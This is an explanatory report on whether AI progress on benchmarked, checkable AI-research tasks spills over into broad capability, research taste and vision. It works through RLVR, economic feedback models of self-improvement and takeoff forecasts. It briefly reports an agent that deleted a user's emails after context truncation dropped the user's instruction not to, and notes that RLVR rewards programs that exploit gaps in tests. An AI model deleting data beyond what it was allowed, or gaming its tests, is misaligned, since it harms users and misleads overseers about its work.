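# Narrow and broad gains from AI-automated AI research: whether progress on benchmarked tasks spreads to learning efficiency, research taste and vision

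## The question and the terms it needs

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. AI systems now do much of this work, especially the parts that a computer can grade. In early 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left an AI agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files on its own) to improve one of his company's models overnight. The agent ran 37 experiments, and Lütke reported a 19 per cent gain in performance (Kahn, 2026, *'The Karpathy Loop'*).

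The company's model scored better overnight on the measures Lütke had chosen, while the agent that worked on it stayed the same. It is much less clear what else improved. Nobody can tell from this result whether the next model will learn a new job from fewer examples, or whether such an agent could have worked out for itself that this model was the thing to improve.

*Narrow capability* is skill at tasks with a fixed, checkable score, especially the benchmarked parts of AI R&D. *Broad capability* is skill across open-ended and economically valuable work, including learning from little experience, judging which experiments to run and choosing problems that matter. A *spillover* is a gain in broad capability caused by a gain in narrow capability. The terms "narrow" and "broad" come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026). Forecasts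 of fast progress depend on the size of the spillover. If it is small, AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms while most other work, including the harder parts of research, speeds up far less.

Economists use two more terms to describe such feedback. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. If a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency raised broad capability by 0.2 per cent, the elasticity would be 0.2. A *self-sustaining acceleration* is progress that keeps speeding up through its own feedback, without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power.

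Experts disagree about whether skill at AI R&D would carry over to other tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants thought it obvious that an AI system good enough to do AI R&D would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected that developers would still have to gather data and adapt their systems for each new field.

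### The stages of AI R&D and their checks

A *verifiable task* is one whose result a computer can check automatically and with little compute. The standard example is writing code that must pass a set of tests. AI R&D includes many such tasks, but some stages have more of them than others. The table follows an imagined project to speed up language model training.

| Stage | Example | Automatic check |
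|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Deciding that training speed, and not the quality of the data, deserves the next two months | None |
| Designing experiments | Picking three changes to try out of thirty, and the size of model to try them on | Indirect: a score arrives once the experiment has run |
| Coding | Writing the change into the training script | Yes: tests, and comparison with the old script's output |
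| Running | Keeping the job alive, and recording time and error | Yes: the job finishes and the numbers are there |
| Interpreting | Deciding whether a 2 per cent gain is luck, and whether it would hold in a larger model | Partial: repeat runs can rule out luck, but no test grades the explanation |

Toner and colleagues make roughly the same distinction by occupation. Research engineers write code, fix bugs and monitor experiments, while research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results. AI appeared to help most with engineering. When they published in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the higher-level work of proposing experiments and setting direction.

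That has since changed for part of it. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), one model proposes experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a second, fixed model writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn could score the proposals because they had already chosen the problem and written the scoring script. In most cases, an experiment's design can probably be checked once somebody has decided what counts as success, but that decision belongs to the stage that has no check.

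Companies draw a similar boundary in their own accounts. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, whose top level requires a system to work without human involvement to identify a problem, decide what work it needs, and develop, test and deploy a solution. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that none of the AI R&D it had measured was at that level.

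### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Automatic checks also matter because developers use them to train models. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and its *weights*, the billions of numbers inside it, determine how probable each next token is. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, changes those weights using the model's own attempts at checkable tasks.

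Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes eight programs, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A computer runs all eight against the same tests. Five fail on lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle numbers, and three pass every test. Each passing program gets a reward of 1 and each failing one gets 0.

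The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. In a common version of the method, the training software subtracts this average from each reward, so that a passing program counts +0.625 and a failing one −0.375. It then adjusts the weights to make the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less so, in proportion to these numbers. In symbols, if program *yᵢ* answers task *x* with reward *rᵢ*, and *r̄* is the average, the weights *θ* move in the direction

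Σᵢ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*; *θ*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the program and ∇ marks the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. The software repeats the procedure over a large collection of tasks.

If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so the useful tasks are those it solves some of the time. The check covers only the result, but the update strengthens everything the model wrote on the way there, including habits such as trying a small case first or rechecking a doubtful step. These habits might help on other tasks, which is one reason to hope for spillover. However, the update also strengthens programs that pass by exploiting a gap in the tests.

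When answers can't be checked automatically, developers can use a *reward model*, a separate model trained to score answers, often from human ratings. Developers could reward research proposals this way, but the score would estimate how much the raters would have liked a proposal, which is different from whether the research would have worked.

### Four abilities that are hard to score

*Learning efficiency*, also called sample efficiency, is how much a system improves per unit of data or experience. A researcher who can read error logs in an unfamiliar format after seeing three examples has learned efficiently. If one system reaches a given error rate on a new task after 50 examples and another needs 500, the first is ten times as efficient on that task.

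*Continual learning*, or online learning, is lasting improvement from experience during use. A person shows it when she loses an afternoon because she asked the computing cluster for the wrong kind of memory, and does not repeat the mistake later that week or the following month. Learning efficiency is a separate property, because it measures how much a system learns from each example, not whether the learning lasts. A model might pick up a format from three examples but lose it when the conversation ends, while a developer who retrained a model every week on a huge amount of new data would get lasting improvement but very little per example.

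Today's language models mostly lack continual learning in her sense. Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. Lee explains in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* that anything a deployed model learns after that has to be kept in one of two places. One is the *context window*, the text the model can take in at once, which was around a million tokens for leading models when he wrote. The other is notes that the agent saves to files and reads back later.

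Lee compares the arrangement to an office that gets a different temporary worker every week, each of whom spends Friday writing instructions for the next. Good notes pass on facts quite well, but they pass on much less of the hunches a person builds up and can't put into words, which is why Lee has doubts about AI scientists. Even plain facts can be lost. Lee describes a user who asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion without deleting any. The agent started deleting them after the software shortened its context and dropped the restriction.

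On Wednesday our researcher has five ideas and enough computing time to test two. She picks the two that would teach her something even if they failed. When one of them gives a suspiciously large improvement, she looks for a bug before trusting the result. *Research taste* is this judgement about which experiments to run and what their results mean. Jaffe and Sherburn measure the experimental part of it as the computing time a human expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model's experiments need to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours on a chip and the model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. The ratio applies only to the tasks, budget and experts in the comparison.

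*Vision* is judgement about which problems and long-run directions are worth pursuing (not image processing). A team uses it to decide whether to spend another quarter on training speed or look for a different way for models to learn. Jaffe and Sherburn instead count the choice of problems as part of taste, though their benchmark leaves it out, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also lists "choosing which problems matter" under research taste and judgement. Taste and vision are worth separating because an experiment on a small model returns a result within hours, whereas a choice of direction may take years to prove right, and researchers rarely learn what the other direction would have yielded. A high score for taste is therefore weak evidence about vision.

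### Two kinds of spillover, and a joint rise that is neither

Narrow gains can spread by two routes. *Transfer through training* happens within a single model, as when RLVR on mathematics and code also makes the model better at judging a research plan. In *transfer through discovery*, an agent with narrow research skill finds a method, developers use it to train new models, and those models are broadly better. The agent itself need not improve or be good at anything except the search. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, finds a learning algorithm that needs little data and can update a model's weights during deployment.

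Narrow and broad scores can also rise together without any spillover, because developers spend money on both. The same company buys more chips, collects more coding tasks for RLVR and pays experts to write examples of good judgement in law or biology. Its next model then improves on both narrow and broad tasks. Anthropic, for example, gives each new model a script that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic also took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong approach, and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These figures don't show whether the first improvement contributed to the second.

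A little algebra makes the problem plain. Let *S* stand for general spending on compute, data and staff, *N* for narrow capability and *B* for broad capability, and suppose that

*N* = *aS* and *B* = *bS* + *cN*.

The number *c* is the spillover. Across a series of models, *B* rises by *b/a* + *c* for every unit of *N*, and a chart of the two scores shows only that sum. With *a* = 1, the chart looks the same whether *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0 or *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5. But once AI agents began to raise *N* by themselves without extra spending, *B* would rise half as fast as *N* in the second case, where there is spillover, and would not change in the first.

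Finding *c* requires raising *N* while holding everything else constant. For transfer through training, this means a controlled experiment in which researchers take two copies of one model, train one with RLVR on narrow tasks, and test both on broad tasks that were absent from the training. Ideally, the other copy gets the same amount of training on something else, because otherwise the benefit of more training of any kind would be mistaken for transfer.

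Such an experiment cannot detect transfer through discovery. To test for that, researchers would train new models with and without the method the agent found, on equal data and compute, and compare them on broad tasks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who built the tool that Lütke used, did the first half of this. He took 20 changes that an agent had found on a small model and applied them to a larger one, and Kahn reports an 11 per cent speed-up in training. This is evidence that the discoveries work across model sizes, but it doesn't show whether a model trained with them learns new things more easily.

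Trends across many models are the natural place to look for a joint rise in narrow and broad scores, but they can't show what caused it. They are more informative when there is no joint rise. If narrow scores rose sharply for two years while broad scores barely moved, a large spillover would be hard to believe unless something else had held the broad scores down. Tests against human researchers and records of AI use at work measure how much taste or vision AI systems have now. That matters for any forecast, but it doesn't show how a system acquired its taste, which could have come by either route or because a developer funded work on it directly.

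## Models of self-improving AI with two kinds of capability

Without such experiments, anyone who forecasts AI progress has to assume how large the spillover is. Some forecasters state this assumption, while others make it implicitly by using a single number for everything an AI system can do. Cunningham and colleagues first model one kind of capability, work out when progress would speed itself up, and then split the capability in two.

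### The feedback graph

The starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever better methods halve the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. *A* rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, judged by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Researchers add to *A* at a rate *Ȧ*, which depends on the number of researchers and on *A* itself, because earlier discoveries can make later ones harder or easier to find.

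Cunningham and colleagues draw this as a graph, with an arrow from each input to what it helps produce. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity. ε(*A*→*Ȧ*) is the strength of the arrow from *A*, the stock of methods, to *Ȧ*, the flow of new ones. If it is above 1, a larger stock brings a more than proportional increase in the flow, so the growth rate of *A* rises even with no extra researchers. Economists have found values well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors.

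AI adds another path. Better algorithms raise AI capability, *C*, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the paths add up. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore

ε(*A*→*Ȧ*) + ε(*A*→*C*) × ε(*C*→*Ȧ*) > 1.

If ε(*A*→*Ȧ*) is 0.4, ε(*A*→*C*) is 2 and ε(*C*→*Ȧ*) is 0.2 (all invented values), the path through AI contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Adding the direct effect of 0.4 gives a total of 0.8. When *A* doubles, *Ȧ* then rises by a factor of only 2^0.8, or 1.74, so the growth rate of *A* falls by 13 per cent. If ε(*C*→*Ȧ*) were 0.4, the total would be 1.2, and the growth rate would rise by 15 per cent each time *A* doubled. Because the elasticities along a path multiply, a path with one very weak link contributes almost nothing, even if its other links are strong.

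The elasticities can also change. If AI agents can do everything in a research project except the parts that need taste, human time becomes the scarce input, and further gains in *C* add less and less to *Ȧ*. A shortage of compute for experiments would have the same effect.

### Broad capability at the end of a branch

In the two-capability version, narrow capability, *C₁*, helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, *C₂*, raises economic output. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, contributes to both, but only *C₁* feeds back into its rate of improvement, *Ȧ*. The condition for *A* to accelerate is the same as before, with *C₁* in place of *C*, and does not depend on *C₂*.

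A company's algorithms could improve faster and faster without a matching acceleration in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues call the sharp division between the two capabilities a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and coding, because results there are also easy to check. They also think its economic effects would be very uneven.

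The model has no arrow from *C₁* to *C₂*, so it leaves out transfer through training. It includes transfer through discovery as the path from *C₁* through *A* to *C₂*. If ε(*A*→*C₂*) is positive and constant, broad capability accelerates whenever algorithmic efficiency does, though it may grow far more slowly. It can fail to accelerate only if this elasticity falls as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the elasticity's rate of change a *superelasticity* and add it to the left side of the condition.

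Suppose the feedback through *A* and *C₁* sums to 1.3, and each 1 per cent rise in *A* cuts ε(*A*→*C₂*) by 0.5 per cent (again, invented values). The sum for broad capability is then 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so algorithms improve at a rising rate while the growth of broad capability slows. A shortage of data could cause this. Ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to beat people at optimising algorithms, since computers already beat them at many well-defined optimisation tasks, but not at practical work with little training data.

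Research taste is hard to classify in this scheme. It is narrow by the definition of *C₁*, because it helps to improve algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues list taste and vision among the things narrow research agents might lack, along with the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. If taste counts as broad, as it does in this report, the model needs an arrow from broad capability back to *Ȧ*.

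Broad capability also supports narrow progress by bringing in revenue. In a separate version of the model, with a single capability, AI raises output, output pays for chips and data, and these raise capability again. Customers mostly pay for broad capability, so a company whose models improved only at narrow tasks would have less to spend on the compute that its narrow research needs.

### Two ways for an acceleration to fizzle out

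Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's authors, wrote a short note on the work for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fade. Most are shortages of data or compute, but two concern generality: capabilities specific to R&D, and capabilities specific to algorithms. They name these two without explaining them, but the paper has a model that appears to match each.

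If capabilities are specific to R&D, as in the case of *C₁* and *C₂* above, AI gets steadily better at AI research but the gains don't reach other work. The feedback inside AI research could continue for a long time, but it wouldn't produce a broad acceleration.

If capabilities are specific to certain algorithms, AI can't improve every part of its own training. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that use one unit of compute each, and AI agents can speed up only one of them. A tenfold speed-up cuts total compute from 2 units to 1.1, a fall of 45 per cent. Another tenfold speed-up cuts it to 1.01, a fall of only 8 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which stalls unless the agents learn to speed up the other process too.

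Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the program that runs an operation on a chip already reaches 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, nobody can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, for example in making a trained model cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. The two problems could easily occur together, if agents found only improvements that made later models better at checkable tasks. Still, Cunningham and Whitfill do not find overwhelming evidence for any of the limits they list, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

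### The calibration

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues return to a single capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is Epoch AI's combined score for a model's results on many benchmarks. They also merge human researchers, AI agents and compute for experiments into one quantity, research effort. They then rearrange the condition so that its left side is a product of three terms.

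| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency, in the long run, from 1 per cent more research effort | About 1 |
| Research effort from capability | Extra research effort from one more index point | Unknown; roughly 9 per cent at most |
| Capability from efficiency | Elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, with capability defined so that one index point multiplies it by about 2.7 | About 6.5 |

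The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 comes from the relation between training compute and index scores, and means that a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the index score by about 15 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra index point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

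There is almost no direct evidence on that middle term, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported working four times as fast with AI, which would require a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. This makes the whole product about 0.56, so a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency leads, through better AI, to a further gain of 0.56 per cent, then 0.31 per cent, and so on until the effect dies away. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining at present.

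The estimate may be closer to the threshold than it appears. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point has been rising, so the most recent point may be worth more. They also list several estimates of efficiency growth besides the tripling, the highest of which, published by Anson Ho in 2026, is a tenfold gain every year. If effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the estimate. Other uncertainties would widen the gap. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold within six months.

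The calibration does not measure spillover, and the paper has no estimate of ε(*A*→*C₂*). Because the index comes from benchmarks, it counts a point gained on scored tasks as a point of general capability. The paper's best guess for the superelasticity is close to zero, because index scores have risen along a nearly straight line as compute multiplied. That trend describes only the index, and taste and vision might follow a different one.

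### An illustration with invented numbers

The example below takes *C₁* and *C₂* from the paper and lets each feed the other. All the numbers are invented. Progress comes in rounds, each of which ends with a new AI model. Let *n* be the percentage gain in *C₁* during a round and *b* the percentage gain in *C₂*. Then

next *n* = 0.6*n* + 0.4*b*
next *b* = *sn* + 0.5*b*.

The 0.6 is the strength of the narrow loop, meaning the share of a narrow gain that returns as further narrow gain. The 0.4 is how much broad capability adds to narrow progress, for instance because an AI with better taste chooses better experiments. The spillover is *s*, and the 0.5 is the share of a broad gain that carries over into the next round. Capability grows steadily if the gains stay the same size from round to round, and accelerates in a self-sustaining way if the gains increase.

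If *s* is 0.5 and the first round has a narrow gain of 10 per cent and no broad gain, the second round has a narrow gain of 6 per cent and a broad gain of 5 per cent. In the third round the narrow gain is 5.6 per cent and the broad gain is 5.5 per cent, and both then settle at about 5.56 per cent. At *s* = 0.3 the gains dwindle, and at *s* = 0.6 they slowly grow.

Cunningham and colleagues have a general test for systems with several loops. Arrange the coefficients in a square table, or matrix, and find its *dominant eigenvalue*, which here is the factor by which all gains end up changing in each round. (They apply the test to continuous growth, and the rounds are a simplification.) For two quantities, neither of which can sustain itself, the test for acceleration reduces to

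(1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) < 0.4 × *s*.

The left side is the product of the amounts by which each capability's own loop falls short of 1. The right side is the product of the links from each capability to the other. The inequality holds when *s* is above 0.5.

| Narrow loop | Spillover *s* | Gains in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Both shrink by 24 per cent a round |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Both shrink by 10 per cent a round |
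| 0.6 | 0.5 | Both hold steady |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Both grow by about 4 per cent a round |
| 1.1 | 0 | Narrow gains grow by 10 per cent a round, broad gains halve |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | Both grow by about 16 per cent a round |

How long broad gains persist matters as much as their size. At *s* = 0.3 the gains shrink, but they would hold steady if 0.7 of each broad gain carried over instead of 0.5. Broad gains might persist if they consisted of a better way of learning that every later model could use, and fade if they came from training data that was useful for only one generation. The spillover may also be short-lived. If *s* were 0.6 for one round and zero afterwards, a narrow gain of 10 would be followed by gains of 6, 6, 4.8 and 3.5, which would keep shrinking towards zero.

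A spillover too weak to cause acceleration can still increase both narrow and broad gains. With no spillover, the initial narrow gain of 10 points adds up to 25 points of narrow gain over all rounds and no broad gain. With *s* = 0.3, it adds up to 62.5 points of narrow gain and 37.5 points of broad gain.

In the last two rows of the table, by contrast, narrow capability can sustain its own acceleration. Without spillover, narrow gains keep growing while broad gains vanish. With a spillover of 0.1, broad gains grow too, but settle at only about 0.15 of the narrow ones. Broad capability would seem to stagnate for a while, but at 16 per cent growth a round, broad gains would match the initial narrow gains after about 13 rounds. With a narrow loop of 0.6, the same spillover would have very little effect. A forecaster who knew only that some spillover exists could therefore not tell which of these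 futures to expect, and would also need to know how large it is, how long it lasts and how strong the narrow loop is.

### Research taste in the AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Model*, which forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, divides research skill into coding and research taste. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published the model in December 2025. The model simulates three stages. First, AI systems become able to replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. Their research taste then improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher. After that, they do all the research themselves and may go on to superintelligence, which means being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

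In the model, taste rises with *effective compute*, the amount of compute that developers would need to train an equally good model with the methods of a fixed date. Buying chips and finding better algorithms both raise it. With the median parameters, a 1 per cent rise in effective compute improves AI taste by 0.248 per cent, so a doubling makes each experiment about 19 per cent more valuable. But ideas also become harder to find, and each time software efficiency doubles, the company needs about 24 per cent more research effort to keep improving it at the same rate (an elasticity of 0.315). Better taste alone doesn't quite make up for this, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of the simulations, though, taste improves fast enough for the doublings to speed up with no additional compute or coding.

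The 0.248 elasticity is an assumption about spillover. The model treats all increases in effective compute alike. If a coding agent cuts the cost of training by rewriting chip programs, the next AI model gains as much taste as it would from an equivalent purchase of chips or a new way of learning. This is transfer through discovery at a fixed rate. The simulated improvement after full coding automation is too fast if efficiency gains from narrow search do little for taste, and may be too slow if narrow search turns up better learning methods.

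The forecasters estimated the rate from historical data on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on a variety of metrics. This is reasonable, since nobody has a long series of taste measurements. But skills with a historical record are usually ones that people could score, and AI may improve fastest on those. The historical rates also reflect developers' spending on data for those particular skills, which would not automatically continue if progress came from algorithms alone.

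Small disagreements about this rate have large effects. In the December median case, the rate would have to be 27 per cent higher for taste alone to sustain acceleration. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published the values that three of its forecasters use for the slope of AI taste against effective compute. Eli Lifland had just raised his median from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from a test of taste. Brendan Halstead's was 2.69 and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 3. If the elasticity rises in proportion to the slope and everything else stays at its December value, Halstead's figure is almost exactly at the threshold, Lifland's is below it and Kokotajlo's is above it.

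These differences mostly affect how quickly events would unfold after coding is automated. In December Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three. The date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on trends in coding. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August forecasts were slightly earlier still. The AI Futures Project published a further update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, in November 2026. From August on, the forecasts assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, without delays that governments might impose.

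The August version of the model also simulates training runs, because a company must train a new AI model before it benefits from most software improvements. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The same delay applies to transfer through discovery, where a new method doesn't improve an AI's research taste until a model trained with it is ready.

Kokotajlo expects narrow and broad progress to go together. He guesses that research taste should be improving significantly by the time AI agents speed up coding tenfold or more. He thinks continual learning and data efficiency are the two most plausible limits of current systems, but doubts that AI R&D needs breakthroughs in either before it can accelerate dramatically. He expects those breakthroughs to come soon after the acceleration. In the terms of the illustration, he expects the narrow loop to become strong by itself and then produce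 a large spillover.

Halstead has raised the opposite possibility, that the speed-up of coding could level off. This could happen if research needs both narrow technical skill and what he calls "epistemics and alignment" (AI systems' reasoning about what is true and their reliability in doing what people want), and the second pair improves more slowly.

The simulations rely on a second assumption about spillover near their end. The model tracks skill at AI R&D, and the forecasters convert this into milestones for ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, using a method they describe as very rough. Someone who accepted every figure for coding and taste could still reject the date for superintelligence if they thought skill at AI R&D carries over poorly to other work.

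### What the models can establish

Simpler models usually make a stronger assumption about generality. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* has one loop, in which better AI supplies more cognitive labour for research and research produces better AI. The loop starts after AI has automated AI research, so the question of whether coding skill would spread to taste no longer arises. Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and does not treat taste as a separate skill. Kwa regards early taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and ignores later taste.

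In Kwa's model, the share of AI R&D that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100 per cent without reaching it. Human researchers spend all their time on the remaining tasks. When AI can do 99 per cent, they can give each remaining task a hundred times the labour it would otherwise have had. The median date for reaching 99 per cent is late 2032. But if taste and vision don't improve along with other capabilities, the curve could level off well below 99 per cent, and the date would be of little use.

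Models are useful for showing that a conclusion does not follow. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. The graph by Cunningham and colleagues refutes "unquestionably", because growth slows even with full automation of research if the difficulty of finding ideas rises quickly enough. The two-row example shows that broad capability could stagnate while narrow capability accelerates, and that a weak spillover would be enough to prevent this. We can establish both results without knowing the true parameter values, but we would need those values to make a forecast.

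A model's form can also determine its answer before any data are used. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether additional research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Taste is one reason it might, since a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far the companies shifted between labour and compute as relative prices changed. With compute measured directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour can't replace experiments at all. An intelligence explosion driven by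 software alone is therefore plausible if the elasticity is 2.58, but implausible if it is zero.

Whitfill and Wu used the same weak data in both cases. For lack of better information, they assumed that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year. They don't claim to know which version is right.

In August the AI Futures Project compared three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up AI gives to programmers, and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, though they said their existing views might have influenced the inputs. This agreement is not evidence about spillover, because none of the methods measures taste and all three feed into the same simulated takeoff.

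Kwa criticised the AI Futures model for its sensitivity to a parameter that governs whether each doubling in task length is easier than the last. Depending on the parameter's value, the Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 or 2049. The usual remedy would be to test a model against past data. Kwa would like to do this with his own model but thinks it probably isn't feasible, because AI did very little of the AI R&D work before 2025.

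## Arguments that gains on checkable tasks stay narrow, and the replies

Some critics doubt that AI systems' skill at checkable tasks can spread to other parts of research without new data from the outside world. Others think it might, but expect one slow or unteachable part of research to hold back the rest.

### Practice needs real problems

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the most detailed argument that automated AI R&D would stay narrow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. His argument runs as follows:

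1. An AI system becomes good at a task only by practising it.
2. Practice requires real problems and a way to tell whether an attempt worked, and for most jobs AI companies have no such data.
3. Better learning efficiency can't make up for data that do not exist.
4. Simulations can't supply the data either.
5. So an AI that improves itself inside a datacentre will raise its benchmark scores without becoming broadly capable. Broad capability has to wait until companies put AI to work across the economy.

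Reed argues that AI needs practice because its abilities are so uneven. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lost at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, where an engineer spends a week fixing a single failure in a leading model. If gains from training spread widely, developers would have less reason to pay for this work. But this shows only that gains don't spread completely. A developer might still buy the tasks because they work faster than waiting for skills to carry over. Reed admits that he may have misjudged reinforcement learning, though he thinks AI companies would have shown wide generalisation by now if they had it.

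One reader replied that generality can arrive suddenly. In *grokking*, a neural network that has memorised its training examples begins to solve new ones after much more training. However, researchers have mostly seen this with new examples of the same task, such as arithmetic, which is very different from skill at coding turning into skill at negotiation.

Reed distinguishes data that describes a job from data that records someone doing it. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. He compares training on descriptions to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of chess games.

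This argument is persuasive for jobs like raising investment or negotiating with an armed group, but less so for AI research. Reed makes an exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer. This exception seems to cover research taste too, since the company can record which experiments its researchers proposed, which ones they ran and what happened. Toner and colleagues note that leading AI companies are well placed to collect data on AI research but may lack "last-mile" data, the records a model needs for a particular job in another sector. A model could therefore gain taste in AI research inside the datacentre without getting better at medicine or management.

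Reed's point about learning efficiency is true before deployment, because no learner can learn from nothing. But learning efficiency also determines how long a system must be deployed before it becomes competent. Suppose a sales team gets 20 clear results a day. A system that needs 10,000 results would take 500 days, while one that needs 200 would take 10. Reed doubts that such large gains are coming, partly because he thinks models have improved more through better data than through better algorithms. Some work is also slow for any learner, because experts often need the result of one trial before they can design the next. Toner and colleagues call this serial experimentation. Five trials of a year each would then take five years.

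Reed has two reasons for rejecting simulation. The first is that AI researchers in a datacentre couldn't tell whether a model was really improving at a job they had no access to. Even in coding, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on one benchmark. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that a business needs to know what its customers will choose, and that information doesn't exist until they choose. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the game departs from the plan within about five minutes.

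Hayek's point applies to work that depends on other people's decisions. It is weaker where known physical laws determine the outcome, and developers already train robots in simulation for many tasks. A simulation can also reduce the need for real experience without replacing it. Someone who has practised Twilight Imperium against rough imitations of the other players would probably need fewer real games to become good at it.

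Reed's answer to continual learning matters most for transfer through discovery. If automated researchers invented a method that let a model learn any job within days of deployment, the missing data would hardly matter. Reed replies that the researchers couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test methods on, which he says evolution had.

They would need varied problems, but not necessarily problems from the jobs the model will eventually do. Researchers can keep a programming language, a group of games or a scientific dataset out of a model's training, and then count how many examples each method needs to learn it. People can learn accountancy, after all, although human brains didn't evolve to do it. But the best method on such tests might not be the best at work. One method might learn puzzles from 50 examples while another needs 80,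 yet do worse at sales, where feedback arrives weeks late and is often misleading. Choosing a learning method by testing it on a narrow set of problems is therefore unreliable, which is a weaker claim than Reed's.

The datacentre in Reed's argument is also more isolated than a real AI company, which sells its models and can learn from customers who agree to share data. Reed accepts that a company could recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, but he expects this to be slow and expensive. His argument is strongest as a claim about how quickly broad capability would follow automated AI R&D.

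### Rare ideas and incremental progress

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who works on AI governance, similarly argued in July 2026 that AI advanced quickly in mathematics and coding because developers could use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) there. Most skills have no automatic check. An AI that learned to run a café this way would first have to run a huge number of unprofitable ones. Ord adds that AI research requires people to notice which conceptual problems matter and, occasionally, to have an idea as large as connectionism, the proposal that intelligence can arise from networks of simple units. AI systems haven't yet shown that they can do this. He concludes that automating AI research probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still considers one credible.

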